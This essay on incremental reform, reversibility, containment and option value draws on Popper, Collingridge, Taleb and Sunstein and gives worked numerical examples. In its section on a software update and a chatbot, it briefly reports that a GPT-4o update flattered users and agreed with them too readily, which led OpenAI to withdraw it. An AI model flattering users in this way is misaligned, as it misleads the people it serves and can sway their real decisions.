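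Early results can differ from later ones, even in direction. Tocqueville, the French writer on democracy, distinguished the effects of becoming democratic from the effects of being a democracy. People's aims also change under new institutions, so their behavior in the first year is a poor guide to how their children will behave. Elster adds that early results can look too good. A country that moves from a system that is good at creating resources to one that is good at using them may prosper for a while on what the old system built up.

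Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner made a related argument in "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All" (1979). Some policies have no visible effect below a threshold, and others do harm only after a delay. A town with one bus every two hours may gain no passengers by running one every hour, because people still won't plan their day around it. The council concludes that nobody wants buses, although one every ten minutes might have filled up. When harm is delayed, as with asbestos, a small trial makes a policy look safe when it isn't, which encourages people to expand it.

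An effect may need both wide use and time before it appears. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes at a fixed level of use. In the paper's model, the two kinds of learning together can still miss something. A ten-year pilot in one town and the first month of a national launch may both miss a side effect that appears only after years of national use.

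Popper could answer much of this. His examples, such as unemployment insurance, cover a whole country, so they avoid the problem of starting with unrepresentative firms, though a mistake then affects everyone. He could also let reformers introduce interdependent measures together as a single blueprint, but they would find it harder to tell which measure had which effect. He wanted to relieve the worst suffering rather than reach the best possible society, so failing to reach it would not have troubled him much.

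Popper has no comparable answer to delayed results, since a reformer who compares expected results with actual ones has to wait for the actual ones. Elster is too generous to piecemeal reform when he calls it a good recipe for avoiding disasters. The recipe is to continue as long as results are favourable, so if the early results are good and the late ones terrible, reformers who follow it will keep taking steps that lead to disaster.

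### Harm that spreads through a whole system

Taleb and colleagues treat whether harm stays local or can spread as the main question about a risky action. If the harm stays local, people can weigh it against the benefits in the usual way and recover from a miscalculation. If it can spread everywhere and nobody can reverse it, they face ruin, the term in gambling theory for a loss after which a player cannot continue.

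Ruin makes repeated small risks dangerous. If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin and people take it *n* times, the chance that they survive is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ruin, a single attempt looks safe. After about 7,000 attempts, the chance of ruin is one in two, and it approaches certainty as the attempts continue. Taleb and colleagues add that the harm of ruin is infinite because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. They want people who propose an action that risks ruin to prove it safe. For other actions, they think ordinary risk management is enough.

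They place small amounts of nuclear power in the ordinary category because even a bad accident has a limited reach. They place genetically modified crops in the other because the plants can cross with wild relatives and one variety can feed a large part of the world. Changing one gene is a very small step, so by this standard the size of a step hardly matters if nothing stops its effects from spreading.

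The argument from infinite harm also counts against forbidding a new crop, since a ban might carry some minute chance of ruin, for instance through famine and war. If both choices risk an infinite loss, the calculation can't show which is better. Over repeated attempts, the chance of ruin approaches certainty only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough from one attempt to the next. If the first attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later attempt is half as risky as the one before, the total never exceeds two in 10,000. Maize barely survives without farmers, so a bad variety would spread mainly through seed sales, which governments can stop. Oilseed rape seeds itself along roadsides and crosses with wild plants, so it is a better example of what Taleb and colleagues fear.

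Their distinction between local and spreading harm holds despite these objections. They also make the useful point that analysts can often find out whether a system would let harm spread without knowing what the harm will be. Before 2008, people could see that banks had become more dependent on one another without predicting which loans would fail. In nature, oceans and mountain ranges have long stopped most local disasters from becoming global, but modern transport carries diseases and invasive species across them.

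### Large units and long lead times

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, considered scale because he was concerned with how people correct mistakes in technology. He is best known for the dilemma of control, which is that people can easily change a technology while it is young but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that readers usually take only this dilemma from his work. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, making technologies less sensitive to error, and avoiding the disadvantages of large scale. A system of many small units leaves people more choices than one with a few huge units that need specialised and costly infrastructure.

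In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge argued that large units and long lead times make projects slow and hard to correct. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owners have to guess the demand for electricity ten years ahead, and they get no operating results in the meantime. If they order three more before the first opens, they may repeat its faults three times. With small generators that take a year to install, they can stop adding more after the first bad year.

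The best figures on this come from *Big is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017), which covers 245 large dams in 65 countries. A dam is as indivisible as a bridge, and the paper notes that one that is 90 per cent complete is worth no more than none. The dams took 8.6 years to build on average, and eight in ten were finished late. Costs exceeded estimates by 96 per cent on average but by only 27 per cent at the median, because a minority of projects with very large overruns raised the average.

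Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be 1.4 times its costs, so a cost overrun of 40 per cent would cancel the whole expected gain. Before they opened, 47 per cent of the dams had overrun by at least that much. The share was only 14 per cent for road projects, but just over half for rail projects. The sample also contains no small dams, so the study shows that large dams are poor investments without showing that small ones would be better. Costs overran much less in North America, by 11 per cent on average against 104 per cent elsewhere, which suggests that a rich country can absorb a project that badly hurts a poor one.

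Argentina and Paraguay began the Yacyretá dam in 1973 and finished it in 2011. The World Bank helped pay for it. According to the Bank's own auditors, there were several occasions before the main construction was far advanced when the Bank had good reason to stop the project, but it kept paying. Ansar and colleagues attribute this to the tendency to put more money into a failing project because so much has already been spent on it.

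A long project can be slow and still produce its results too late for anyone to use them to correct mistakes. Burke's slow reformer sees the effect of one step before taking the next, whereas the builders of a dam that takes 38 years spend all that time on a single step. They receive warnings about costs and delays, but they cannot learn how the dam performs until it is built, and every year adds to what they would lose by stopping.

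### Containment

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described the kind of system that makes containment possible. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it responds to the others only through their overall state.

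Simon's illustration was a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room reach a common temperature within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. Somebody who opens a window by mistake in winter will quickly chill one room, but there is time to close the window before the rest of the building gets cold.

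How much a barrier is worth therefore depends on the correction time. Suppose an infection spreads through a hospital ward in days but gets from one ward to the next only once in *B* days on average. If staff need *L* days to notice it and isolate the patients, the chance that it escapes first is roughly

1 − e^(−*L*/*B*)

With *B* at 50 days, the chance is about 10 per cent if staff respond in 5 days and 63 per cent if they take 50. Whether the same wall contains the infection can therefore depend on how good the hospital's testing is. The formula slightly underestimates the chance, because the infection is more likely to escape from a ward with more infected patients.

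Reformers can sometimes create a barrier to contain a change's effects. A special economic zone, for example, applies its trade and investment rules only inside a boundary. A gene drive, a genetic alteration that engineers design to spread through a wild population, has no such barrier unless they build one in.

The simplest barrier is a cap on exposure. In the example of the faulty insulation, exposure grew by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), or 64-fold from 500 houses, in the twelve months that correction took. If the building authority allows no more than *C* times the original number, the growth in exposure is the smaller of

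2^(*L*/*d*) and *C*

A cap of 4 reduces the spread from 64-fold to 4-fold, so 2,000 houses are damp instead of 32,000. The first two doublings still take four months, so the cap doesn't slow builders who stay within it.

The cap does less for the people in the 2,000 houses it allows. The number of damp houses stops growing after four months, but those houses stay damp for eight more, which brings the total to about 20,000 house-months of damp. The total was 91,000 without a cap and 1,400 with correction within two months. If the insulation turns out to be sound, the cap also leaves up to 30,000 households without it for months.

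A cap contains an error only if it takes effect before anyone knows that something is wrong. The authority must refuse a permit for house number 2,001 even though no one has complained and the builder has a satisfied customer waiting. The cap must also limit how far an error can spread. If damp passes through the shared walls of a terrace, a limit on permits does not limit the number of damp houses.

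A fixed cap is open to the objections about thresholds and rare effects, since 2,000 houses may be too few to reveal the fault. One solution is to raise the cap in stages. A drug regulator might allow 1,000 patients, then 30,000 and then everyone. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 would probably appear by the end of the second stage, after about three people had suffered it. Harms that take longer to appear would still go undetected.

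Koh and Sanguanmoo give a mathematical argument for moving caps. In their model, a firm decides how widely to deploy a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm may care too little about harm to others or gain more than its share if all goes well, and it may know things the regulator does not. Each period the regulator sets a ceiling on deployment, which it raises or holds as information arrives from wider use and the passage of time. They prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

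They reason that a firm biased towards deployment will stay below the ceiling only if it has a good reason to wait, in which case its waiting also benefits everyone else. They call the policy a speed limit because it restricts how much use can grow from one period to the next. But it does this by capping reach at each date, and the right cap depends on what people have learned so far. The model assumes perfect enforcement of the ceiling, which real regulators can rarely achieve.

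### Small steps that add up

EBSCO's *Incrementalism* notes that small, gradual changes can together transform a policy or an institution. Lindblom saw this as an advantage of small changes, but the transformation may be one that nobody chose.

Suppose a street has 400 houses, and its drain can cope with the rain from 300 paved front gardens. Owners pave their gardens one at a time to make room for a car. A council that judges each application by its results will find nothing wrong with the first 300, and when the street begins to flood, the council can't blame any single owner. By the time 380 gardens are paved, the flooding is also harder to reverse, because although each owner could dig up the paving in a weekend, the street will go on flooding until 80 of them have done it.

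The usual way of checking results hides this kind of drift. If a ministry raises a fee by 5 per cent every year and asks each time whether people coped with the latest rise, it may get a reassuring answer ten years in a row while the fee goes up by 63 per cent. It would notice more if it also compared each year with the first.

Taleb and colleagues hold that small shocks do not accumulate in a system that recovers from them. Ansar and colleagues reply that Taleb underrates slow damage, citing research on human bones, where tiny cracks from ordinary wear build up and lower the force needed to break a bone. Both can be right, depending on whether the system recovers before the next shock. If it doesn't, reformers need to limit the total as well as each step. The council could have set a limit of 250 paved gardens in the street in advance, and raised it later if it enlarged the drain.

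## Reversibility, and what exactly can be undone

Slowing a change or limiting its reach reduces the harm a mistake does before anyone responds to it. What people can do afterwards depends on how reversible the change is.

Suppose a county closes a branch railway to save money, but the extra road traffic turns out to cost more than the closure saves. In the first month, the county can cancel the closure and call back the train drivers. Ten years later it can still cancel the closure in an afternoon, but by then a contractor has sold the rails for scrap and a supermarket stands where the station was. Reopening the line would cost £90 million and take eight years, and only the national government has the money and the legal power to buy back the land.

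Whether the closure is reversible therefore depends on what people want to undo, what that would cost, how long it would take and who could do it. Revocation means withdrawing the decision, and restoration means returning the affected people or systems to a state acceptably similar to the earlier one. The county can revoke the closure as easily after ten years as after one month. But after ten years, restoring the service is much slower and more expensive, and the county can no longer do it alone.

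Specialists sometimes define reversibility as a property of decisions. In nuclear waste disposal, ICRPaedia's *Reversibility* (2019) defines it as the ability, in principle, to reverse or reconsider decisions as a disposal system takes shape. The economist Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines it by effects instead, as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Where a change falls on this scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how well something else can replace what people have lost. Because the cost of revoking a change varies over time, any estimate of it needs a date.

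Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what people valued. A commuter who only wants to reach the city by eight loses little if a fast bus replaces the train. Someone who loved the old viaduct loses it for good when the county demolishes it, and a replica would not help. These two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the closure is reversible. Verbruggen thinks cost–benefit analysis works in simpler cases but falters in complex ones, where people must weigh things they cannot express in money.

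It matters who can act, because the same cost can be too high for one body and manageable for another. The county may never be able to find £90 million, while a national government could find it in one budget. The passengers cannot reopen the line, and the ministers who could may never have used the train.

### Whether everything is irreversible

Any act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) considers the objection that nobody can ever undo anything. Time runs in one direction, so somebody who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A government that builds a road in May can remove it later, but it cannot change what happened to the land in May.

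If an act is irreversible whenever the time spent on it cannot be recovered, a haircut is as irreversible as an execution, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be useful. Sunstein says that environmentalists who worry about irreversible damage mean a large and lasting change in environmental conditions. He adds that such a change justifies strong precautions only if it is for the worse and serious enough. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but too minor to justify them. He also suggests asking what it would cost to reverse an effect, because people can often restore developed land, and even lost forests, at a price. Someone who plays tennis instead of working cannot recover the afternoon, but she can do the same work on Saturday, and her employer may not mind the difference.

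Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible", and asks whether each only describes a fact or also contains a value judgement. Stirring milk into tea is thermodynamically irreversible, although it does no harm. A doctor calls nerve damage irreversible if the patient will not recover, and an economist calls spending on advertising irreversible because the firm cannot get the money back. An event can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. For example, a builder's broken leg may heal completely, but he doesn't recover the wages he lost while it healed.

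Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 papers that relied on these terms and found that about three quarters didn't define them. Some authors called a change irreversible if nobody could ever reverse it, as with extinction. Others meant that it would not reverse within a period that matters to people, but they chose very different periods. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political time horizon" of less than a century from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The loss of a glacier that needs 3,000 years to grow back would count as irreversible over a century but reversible over 10,000 years.

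Buhr and colleagues also describe research that separates irreversible changes from hysteretic ones. After a hysteretic change, restoring the old conditions does not restore the old state, and people have to push the conditions back past the point where the change began. One of their examples is recovering grassland after juniper trees have taken it over. A manager who removes whatever let the trees in may see no improvement and conclude that the grassland is gone for good, when pushing the conditions back further would bring it back.

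### Delay and the two kinds of loss

Waiting can have irreversible effects, just as acting can. In Sunstein's example, the authorities delay an oil project in Alaska for five years, and the people who would have used the oil in those years never get it. He makes the same point about climate policy. Cutting emissions requires investment that nobody can recover, and it may lead countries to build nuclear power stations, which bring irreversible risks too. We therefore cannot decide what to do just by trying to avoid irreversible harm.

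We can still compare which options each choice leaves open. After a five-year delay, the oil is still in the ground, and the government can decide to drill. After a large spill, it cannot restore the old coastline by the next year. In this case waiting keeps more options open, although it means five years without the oil. But if a regulator holds back a good vaccine for a year, some people die who would have lived. The regulator can end the delay at any time, but approving the vaccine later does not help the people who have already died.

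Sunstein thinks people who talk about irreversible harm mean one of two things. The first is the loss of an option. If people will know more later, it is worth paying something now to keep a choice open, and how much depends on the case. The second is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which people do not value in the way they value money. He thinks the first meaning fits climate change best and the second fits extinction. In *Irreversibility* (2010), he extends the distinction to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

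The two ideas can lead to very different judgments of the same loss. Suppose a house fire destroys a portrait of the owner's grandmother, and the insurer pays its full market price. By the first idea, the owner has lost very little, because she has as much wealth as before and could spend it on anything, but by the second she has lost something that no payment replaces. *Irreversible Loss* (2022) adds that people have reasons to care whether some goods outlast them, and that they may owe it to later generations to preserve those goods.

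For piecemeal reform, the two losses create different problems. A government that loses an option may later discover a mistake and be unable to correct it. If it loses something unique, it may still be able to change its policy and prevent similar losses, but it cannot repair the first one. Sunstein (2018) notes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may also never know whether an attempted repair was enough. For example, officials who compensate a village for a flooded graveyard can't easily tell whether the villagers have got back anything they valued.

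### A software update, a chatbot and the atmosphere

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to computers running its security software. A fault in one file caused a memory error that crashed Windows. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

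A faulty CrowdStrike file crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices. Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but it was enough to disrupt airports and businesses around the world. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did much less for those that had. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for computers that kept crashing before they could receive the corrected file. People had to repair many of these computers one at a time.

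Many systems were running again within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), the number of affected software installations online had returned to about 99 per cent of its level before the update by the evening of 29 July. That was nearly eleven days after the release, about 200 times as long as the company took to withdraw the file. CrowdStrike could revoke the update by itself, but restoring the systems required work by its customers' technicians and help from Microsoft, which stressed in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that this was not a Microsoft incident. Restoring the systems could not undo consequences such as a passenger missing a wedding that Friday.

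In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, it could revoke the update and restore the earlier version in almost a single step, and users didn't have to repair anything to get that version back.

The hard part was noticing the fault. A crashed computer is obvious within seconds, but people who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain. Withdrawing the update also didn't undo the decisions it had already influenced. If the chatbot had encouraged somebody to resign from a good job, restoring the earlier version would not get the job back, and OpenAI would probably never learn of it.

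Carbon dioxide differs from both software cases because it was put in the air by many decisions, and no one person can stop the emissions. Stopping them also would not remove what is already there. Sunstein notes that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so climate change may be irreversible for all practical purposes. He also discusses an argument by the American judge Richard Posner, who points out that carbon dioxide accumulates, so its concentration can keep rising even when emissions stay level or fall.

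Suppose the world emits 10 units in the first year and then cuts emissions by one unit every year, reaching zero in the eleventh. Ignoring what oceans and forests absorb, the world will have added 55 units to the atmosphere, 45 of them after the cuts began. Ending emissions is only revocation, and even that takes ten years in this example. Restoration would require people to remove the gas or wait for natural processes to do so, and the warming would persist for centuries in the meantime.

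CrowdStrike's update spread in just over an hour, and technicians undid most of its effects on computers within eleven days. Carbon dioxide has built up over many generations, which gave people far more time to react but did not make the gas easier to remove.

### How a change becomes harder to undo

Some changes are hard to undo from the start, and others become so through entrenchment, as driving on the left did in Sweden.

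Lindblom's defence of small steps paid little attention to this process. *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), which examines five assumptions behind his theory, argues that he took it for granted that governments can remedy and reverse decisions made in small steps. He and the political scientist Robert Dahl had listed reversibility among the advantages of incrementalism in 1953. According to the paper, however, even a small decision creates institutions and habits, and gains supporters who will fight to keep it. One of Lindblom's examples was a traffic engineer who introduces one-way streets to relieve congestion. If the engineer wanted to restore two-way traffic a few years later, he would have to deal with the residents of the streets that had become quieter.

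The objection is stronger when steps accumulate. Lindblom hoped that many small changes could together transform a society, but each change may gain its own supporters and become the basis for the next. After twenty steps, a government that wants to return to the start may have to win twenty arguments, and may be unable to undo the third step without first undoing the seventeen that followed.

Political scientists call this kind of process path dependence. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, explains it by increasing returns, where each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue and less attractive to leave. He argues that such processes are probably common in politics.

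Suppose the doctors' surgeries in a region can keep patient records on either system A or system B. System B, which nobody uses yet, would save each surgery 10 hours of work a month compared with system A. But surgeries on the same system can exchange records, which saves each of them one hour a month for every other surgery on that system.

If four other surgeries use A, a surgery that switches to B gains 10 hours and loses 4, so it has good reason to switch. If 30 others use A, it gains 10 hours and loses 30, so it stays with A. Yet if all 31 surgeries switched together, each would gain 10 hours. A surgery now loses time by switching alone, even though the equipment is no harder to replace than it was at the beginning. A health authority could still order them all to switch, much as the Swedish parliament made every driver change sides of the road in one night. As A became entrenched, the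 power to reverse the choice passed from the surgeries that made it to an authority that may have other priorities.

*Assessing incrementalism* argues from theory and doesn't count how many small policies governments have tried to undo or how often they succeeded. Some are easy to undo. The Swedish government, for example, raised several speed limits again within two months of the switch. Lindblom's assumption therefore fails as a general rule but holds for many individual steps, so a reformer has to find out whether a particular step can be undone.

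The article also notes that Lindblom did not separate remedy from reversal. An error can sometimes be corrected without reversing the decision that caused it. The traffic engineer can remedy a new traffic jam by retiming the lights, without bringing back two-way traffic, and a government can often improve a pension scheme that it could never abolish. But a remedy can entrench the original decision further. Once the council has bought new traffic lights for the one-way system, it has another reason to keep that system.

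### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge's dilemma of control is that people can't foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and by the time the harms are clear, the technology is entrenched. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) illustrates this with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the effects of air pollution or of lead in petrol. Later everybody could see the effects, but too much else depended on cars. Technologies become entrenched because they grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many.

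It seems that people must either learn to predict the effects of new technologies or find ways to keep developed technologies easy to change. Collingridge thought prediction hopeless. Like Popper, he believed that people will always make mistakes and cannot prove in advance that a decision is right. He therefore wanted them to make corrigible decisions, meaning ones that are easy to correct. A decision is highly corrigible in his sense if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can remove that damage quickly and cheaply.

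This definition covers detection and the size of the harm as well as reversibility. CrowdStrike discovered its mistake and withdrew the file quickly, but the mistake did enormous damage and was expensive to repair, so the release was easy to revoke but not corrigible. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also looked for ways to manage entrenchment and make experts less dogmatic, since a mistake is hard to discover if the experts refuse to consider that they have made one.

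The dilemma is less severe in practice. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have successfully controlled many environmental and safety risks since Collingridge wrote. One reason is that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. An engineer who has never seen a particular engine can still work out much of what its exhaust will contain, because the chemistry of burning fuel is well known. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they required cleaner ones, but they eventually brought the pollution under control.

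Nuclear power is a harder test, because Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma more strongly than any other technology. Predicting how a complex reactor might fail is difficult, but relatively few sites need supervision, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. This record is evidence about controlling accidents, but not about whether a country that depends on nuclear power could easily give it up.

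*Social Control of Technological Risks* also says the dilemma remains serious, and control is harder, when a technology does harm through a newly discovered mechanism, when the harm depends on how people and politicians respond to it, or when the technology is a broad and poorly defined capability. Letting regulation catch up later works only if the environment does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Governments could clean up car exhausts late because much of the dirty air cleared once they did.

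### What corrigibility costs

Collingridge admitted that corrigibility is usually expensive, because people have to pay for things like monitoring and keeping alternatives available. Croy's main objection is that nobody can judge whether corrigibility is worth the money without the predictions that Collingridge ruled out. If people in 1908 could not foresee that cars would pollute the air, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring the pollution or the damage it would do. They still had to decide how much to spend on corrigibility, since no manufacturer can spend its whole budget on finding and correcting errors.

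Croy makes a similar objection to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and a practically infinite number remain, so what matters is how many of them are desirable. People need some ability to predict to identify the desirable ones. Even if mistakes are certain to occur, they may be too small or rare to be worth preparing for. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be at least as reasonable.

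Collingridge thought people could judge how flexible a system is by examining the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. For example, they can find out how long an adjustment takes to work before they know which adjustment they will need. Croy replies that people build systems to achieve something at an acceptable cost, not for the sake of flexibility, and that whether a system does so also depends on the world around it.

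Collingridge and Croy are right about different things. Suppose a hospital can choose between two systems for patient records. The one that is easier to leave costs £200,000 a year more, but leaving the other would cost an extra £4 million. The hospital's engineers can estimate the £4 million by examining the two systems, as Collingridge says. But the more expensive system pays for itself only if the chance of having to leave is greater than 5 per cent a year. To judge that, the hospital has to predict how the supplier will behave and what its doctors will need, as Croy says.

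The CrowdStrike failure supports Collingridge more than this example does. An update that can stop a computer from starting can also stop it from receiving the next update. Anybody who knew how the software worked could have seen this without predicting which file would contain a fault. Genus and Stirling add, in Collingridge's defense, that people may be able to avoid big mistakes by using lessons from similar decisions, even if they know little about how the new technology will operate. For example, a planner who has studied long, expensive building projects has some idea of what can go wrong with the next one.

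Croy wants to keep corrigibility. He thinks people rarely know nothing or everything, and compares the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose effects were much easier to forecast. If people knew nothing, he says, they might as well choose at random. If they know a little, they should pursue a varied set of options and make sure some are corrigible. As they learn more, they can concentrate on the most promising ones. If experience shows that a particular failure would be dangerous, that can justify both corrigibility and slow development.

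His remedy has the advantage of requiring less prediction. A country that develops several sources of energy does not need to know which one will fall short, as long as it can expand the others. The remedy also avoids the expense of building in corrigibility everywhere, which might leave too little money for anything else.

But a corrigible option helps only as long as people can still switch to it. If one surgery keeps using system B while 30 others come to depend on A, the region still has an alternative, but hardly any of the 30 can afford to switch to it. Somebody would have to keep B good enough, and keep enough surgeries using it, for switching to remain realistic. This becomes more expensive as A spreads.

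A mixture of options also gives no protection against a mistake that spreads from one option to everything else. Suppose a country tries five ways of controlling an agricultural pest. It can withdraw four within a season, but the fifth is an insect that breeds in the wild. If the insect attacks native species, the other four methods will not bring it back under control. Croy's remedy would allow this mixture until experience showed the danger, and by then the insect might have crossed the border. But people could know from the start that the insect breeds, even if they did not know what else it would eat. They can therefore require anyone who proposes an option they could not withdraw to show first what would contain it.

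## What it is worth to keep a choice open

Croy doubted that anyone could judge what corrigibility is worth without making predictions. Economists had already worked out how to calculate this value from a few predictions. They call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

Suppose a justice ministry could save £10 million in the first year by closing a region's local courthouses and holding small-claims hearings by video. There is a 60 per cent chance that people would accept the new hearings, which would save another £20 million in later years. There is a 40 per cent chance that they wouldn't, and abandoned claims, unpaid debts and repeated hearings would then cost £40 million.

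If developers will turn the empty buildings into flats, nobody can undo the closure. Closing now is then worth, on average and in millions of pounds,

10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 40 = 6

Never closing is worth zero, so an ordinary cost–benefit analysis favours closure. But a neighbouring region has already moved its hearings to video and will publish the results in a year. If the ministry waits, it gives up the first year's £10 million, but it closes the courthouses only if the results are good:

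0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12

Waiting is worth twice as much as closing now, because it costs £10 million and avoids an average loss of £16 million. A ministry that waited and saw bad results would keep its courthouses, so the £40 million loss does not count towards the value of waiting. A planner can easily miss this by averaging the good and bad outcomes too early. That average is −£4 million for the later years, which makes closing in a year's time look pointless and waiting look worthless.

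Two papers established the general result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when an activity can be done now or later but not undone, such as developing wild land, uncertainty about its environmental costs can lower its net benefit, and an efficient policy will then generally restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often. Neither result depends on a dislike of risk. The ministry in the example does better to wait even though it cares only about the average outcome.

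*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares two ways economists measure the gain. The first, quasi-option value, is the value of the coming information to a ministry that has decided to wait, which is 12 here. The second is the advantage of being able to postpone over having to choose now or never. It is only 6, because the ministry gives up a closure worth 6 when it waits.

Waiting has this value only if the ignorance can be resolved, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. When people can choose how much of something to do each year, the prospect of learning may make them less careful, since they expect to correct course later. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that, for a good whose consumption may cause future damage, expected scientific progress justifies an early cut only if people's prudence (roughly, their urge to save against an uncertain future) is more than twice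 their aversion to risk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more encouraging, finding that the prospect of learning justifies early caution more widely than economists had recognised, although not for people who are very reluctant to move consumption from one period to another.

### A closure that the ministry can undo

Now suppose the ministry keeps the empty courthouses and can reopen them at a cost of *c*. It closes them today, takes the first year's saving, and reopens them if the video hearings fail. This is worth

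10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × *c* = 22 − 0.4*c*

which is more than 12, the value of waiting, as long as *c* is below 25. If reopening costs £5 million, closing now is worth 20. The ministry would gain from acting at once even though it is no better informed than before.

The ministry can also work out how much to spend on reversibility. If reopening costs £5 million, it could spend up to £8 million on keeping the buildings in repair and still do better than by waiting. If reopening costs between £25 million and £40 million, the ministry should wait rather than close now, even though reopening would still be worthwhile after a failure. Above £40 million, it would accept the failure rather than reopen, and closing is again worth £6 million.

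The formula no longer includes the loss of £40 million. Video hearings that could lose £400 million would be just as worth trying, provided the ministry could still abandon them at a cost of £5 million before the loss occurred.

### If only trying teaches anything

Waiting was worthwhile because the neighbouring region was running the experiment. Suppose instead that no other region has tried video hearings, or that the neighbours are so different that their results are little guide to this one. The ministry would then learn nothing by waiting a year. Closing at that point would still be worth −4, so the ministry would not close, and waiting would be worth 0. Closing immediately is worth 6 even if it is irreversible, so it is better than waiting.

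Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, argues that if people can learn about a genetically modified crop only by releasing it, and cannot recall it afterwards, the argument for delay may disappear. This conclusion is uncomfortable because these are the releases that Taleb and colleagues most want to prevent. It follows from the assumption that people must either release the crop fully or learn nothing about it.

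A pilot usually offers something in between. Suppose the ministry closes one courthouse in ten, irreversibly, and the pilot shows clearly whether video hearings work. It saves £1 million in the first year. If the results are good, it closes the rest and gains the full 20, and if they are bad, it is stuck with a tenth of the loss:

1 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 4 = 11.4

This is almost as good as free information from next door. If the pilot gives a clear answer with probability *s*, and the ministry leaves the other courthouses open when the answer is unclear, the pilot is worth 0.6 + 10.8*s*. That is more than closing every courthouse at once is worth if *s* is above one half. So a small-scale pilot can recover most of the value the ministry lost when it could no longer learn by waiting, unless the pilot is as misleading as Elster feared.

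### If nobody notices the failure

The ministry can reopen the courthouses only if it finds out that the video hearings have failed, and that may be hard. If somebody gives up on recovering £600 from a builder because she cannot work the software, the only trace in the court's figures is a fall in the number of cases, which looks like an improvement.

Let *r* be the probability that the ministry notices a failure in time, and let reopening cost 5. A failure then costs 5 if the ministry notices it and 40 if it doesn't. Closing now is worth

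10 + 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × [5*r* + 40(1 − *r*)] = 6 + 14*r*

If the ministry never notices, *r* is 0 and the closure is worth 6, the same as if the buildings had become flats. The closure is better than waiting for the neighbours' results only if *r* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Suppose the ministry notices half of all failures. Making reopening free would add £1 million to the value of closing, while detecting every failure would add £7 million. Once a change is cheap to undo, spending more on monitoring will usually do more good than further reducing the cost of undoing it.

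### The case for bolder trials

In *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008), the legal scholar Yair Listokin uses these calculations to argue that uncertainty makes a policy more attractive when governments can reverse it. They can drop the policy after one period if it fails and keep it indefinitely if it succeeds. Listokin is arguing against Burke, who treated uncertainty about a reform as a reason to take a smaller step.

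In his main example, an existing policy yields $50 a year. A new one costs $20 to introduce and has a one-in-five chance of yielding $120 a year; otherwise it yields nothing. The new policy is worse on average, more expensive and riskier. But with future benefits discounted at 10 per cent a year, keeping the old policy for ever is worth $500, while trying the new one for a year and going back if it fails is worth about $586.

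The courthouse example shows why a wider spread of outcomes makes a reversible choice worth more. Suppose success in later years would bring 50 instead of 20 and failure would cost 85 instead of 40. The average is still −4, so an irreversible closure is still worth 6. But if the ministry is sure to notice a failure and can reverse the closure for 5, the closure is now worth 38 instead of 20.

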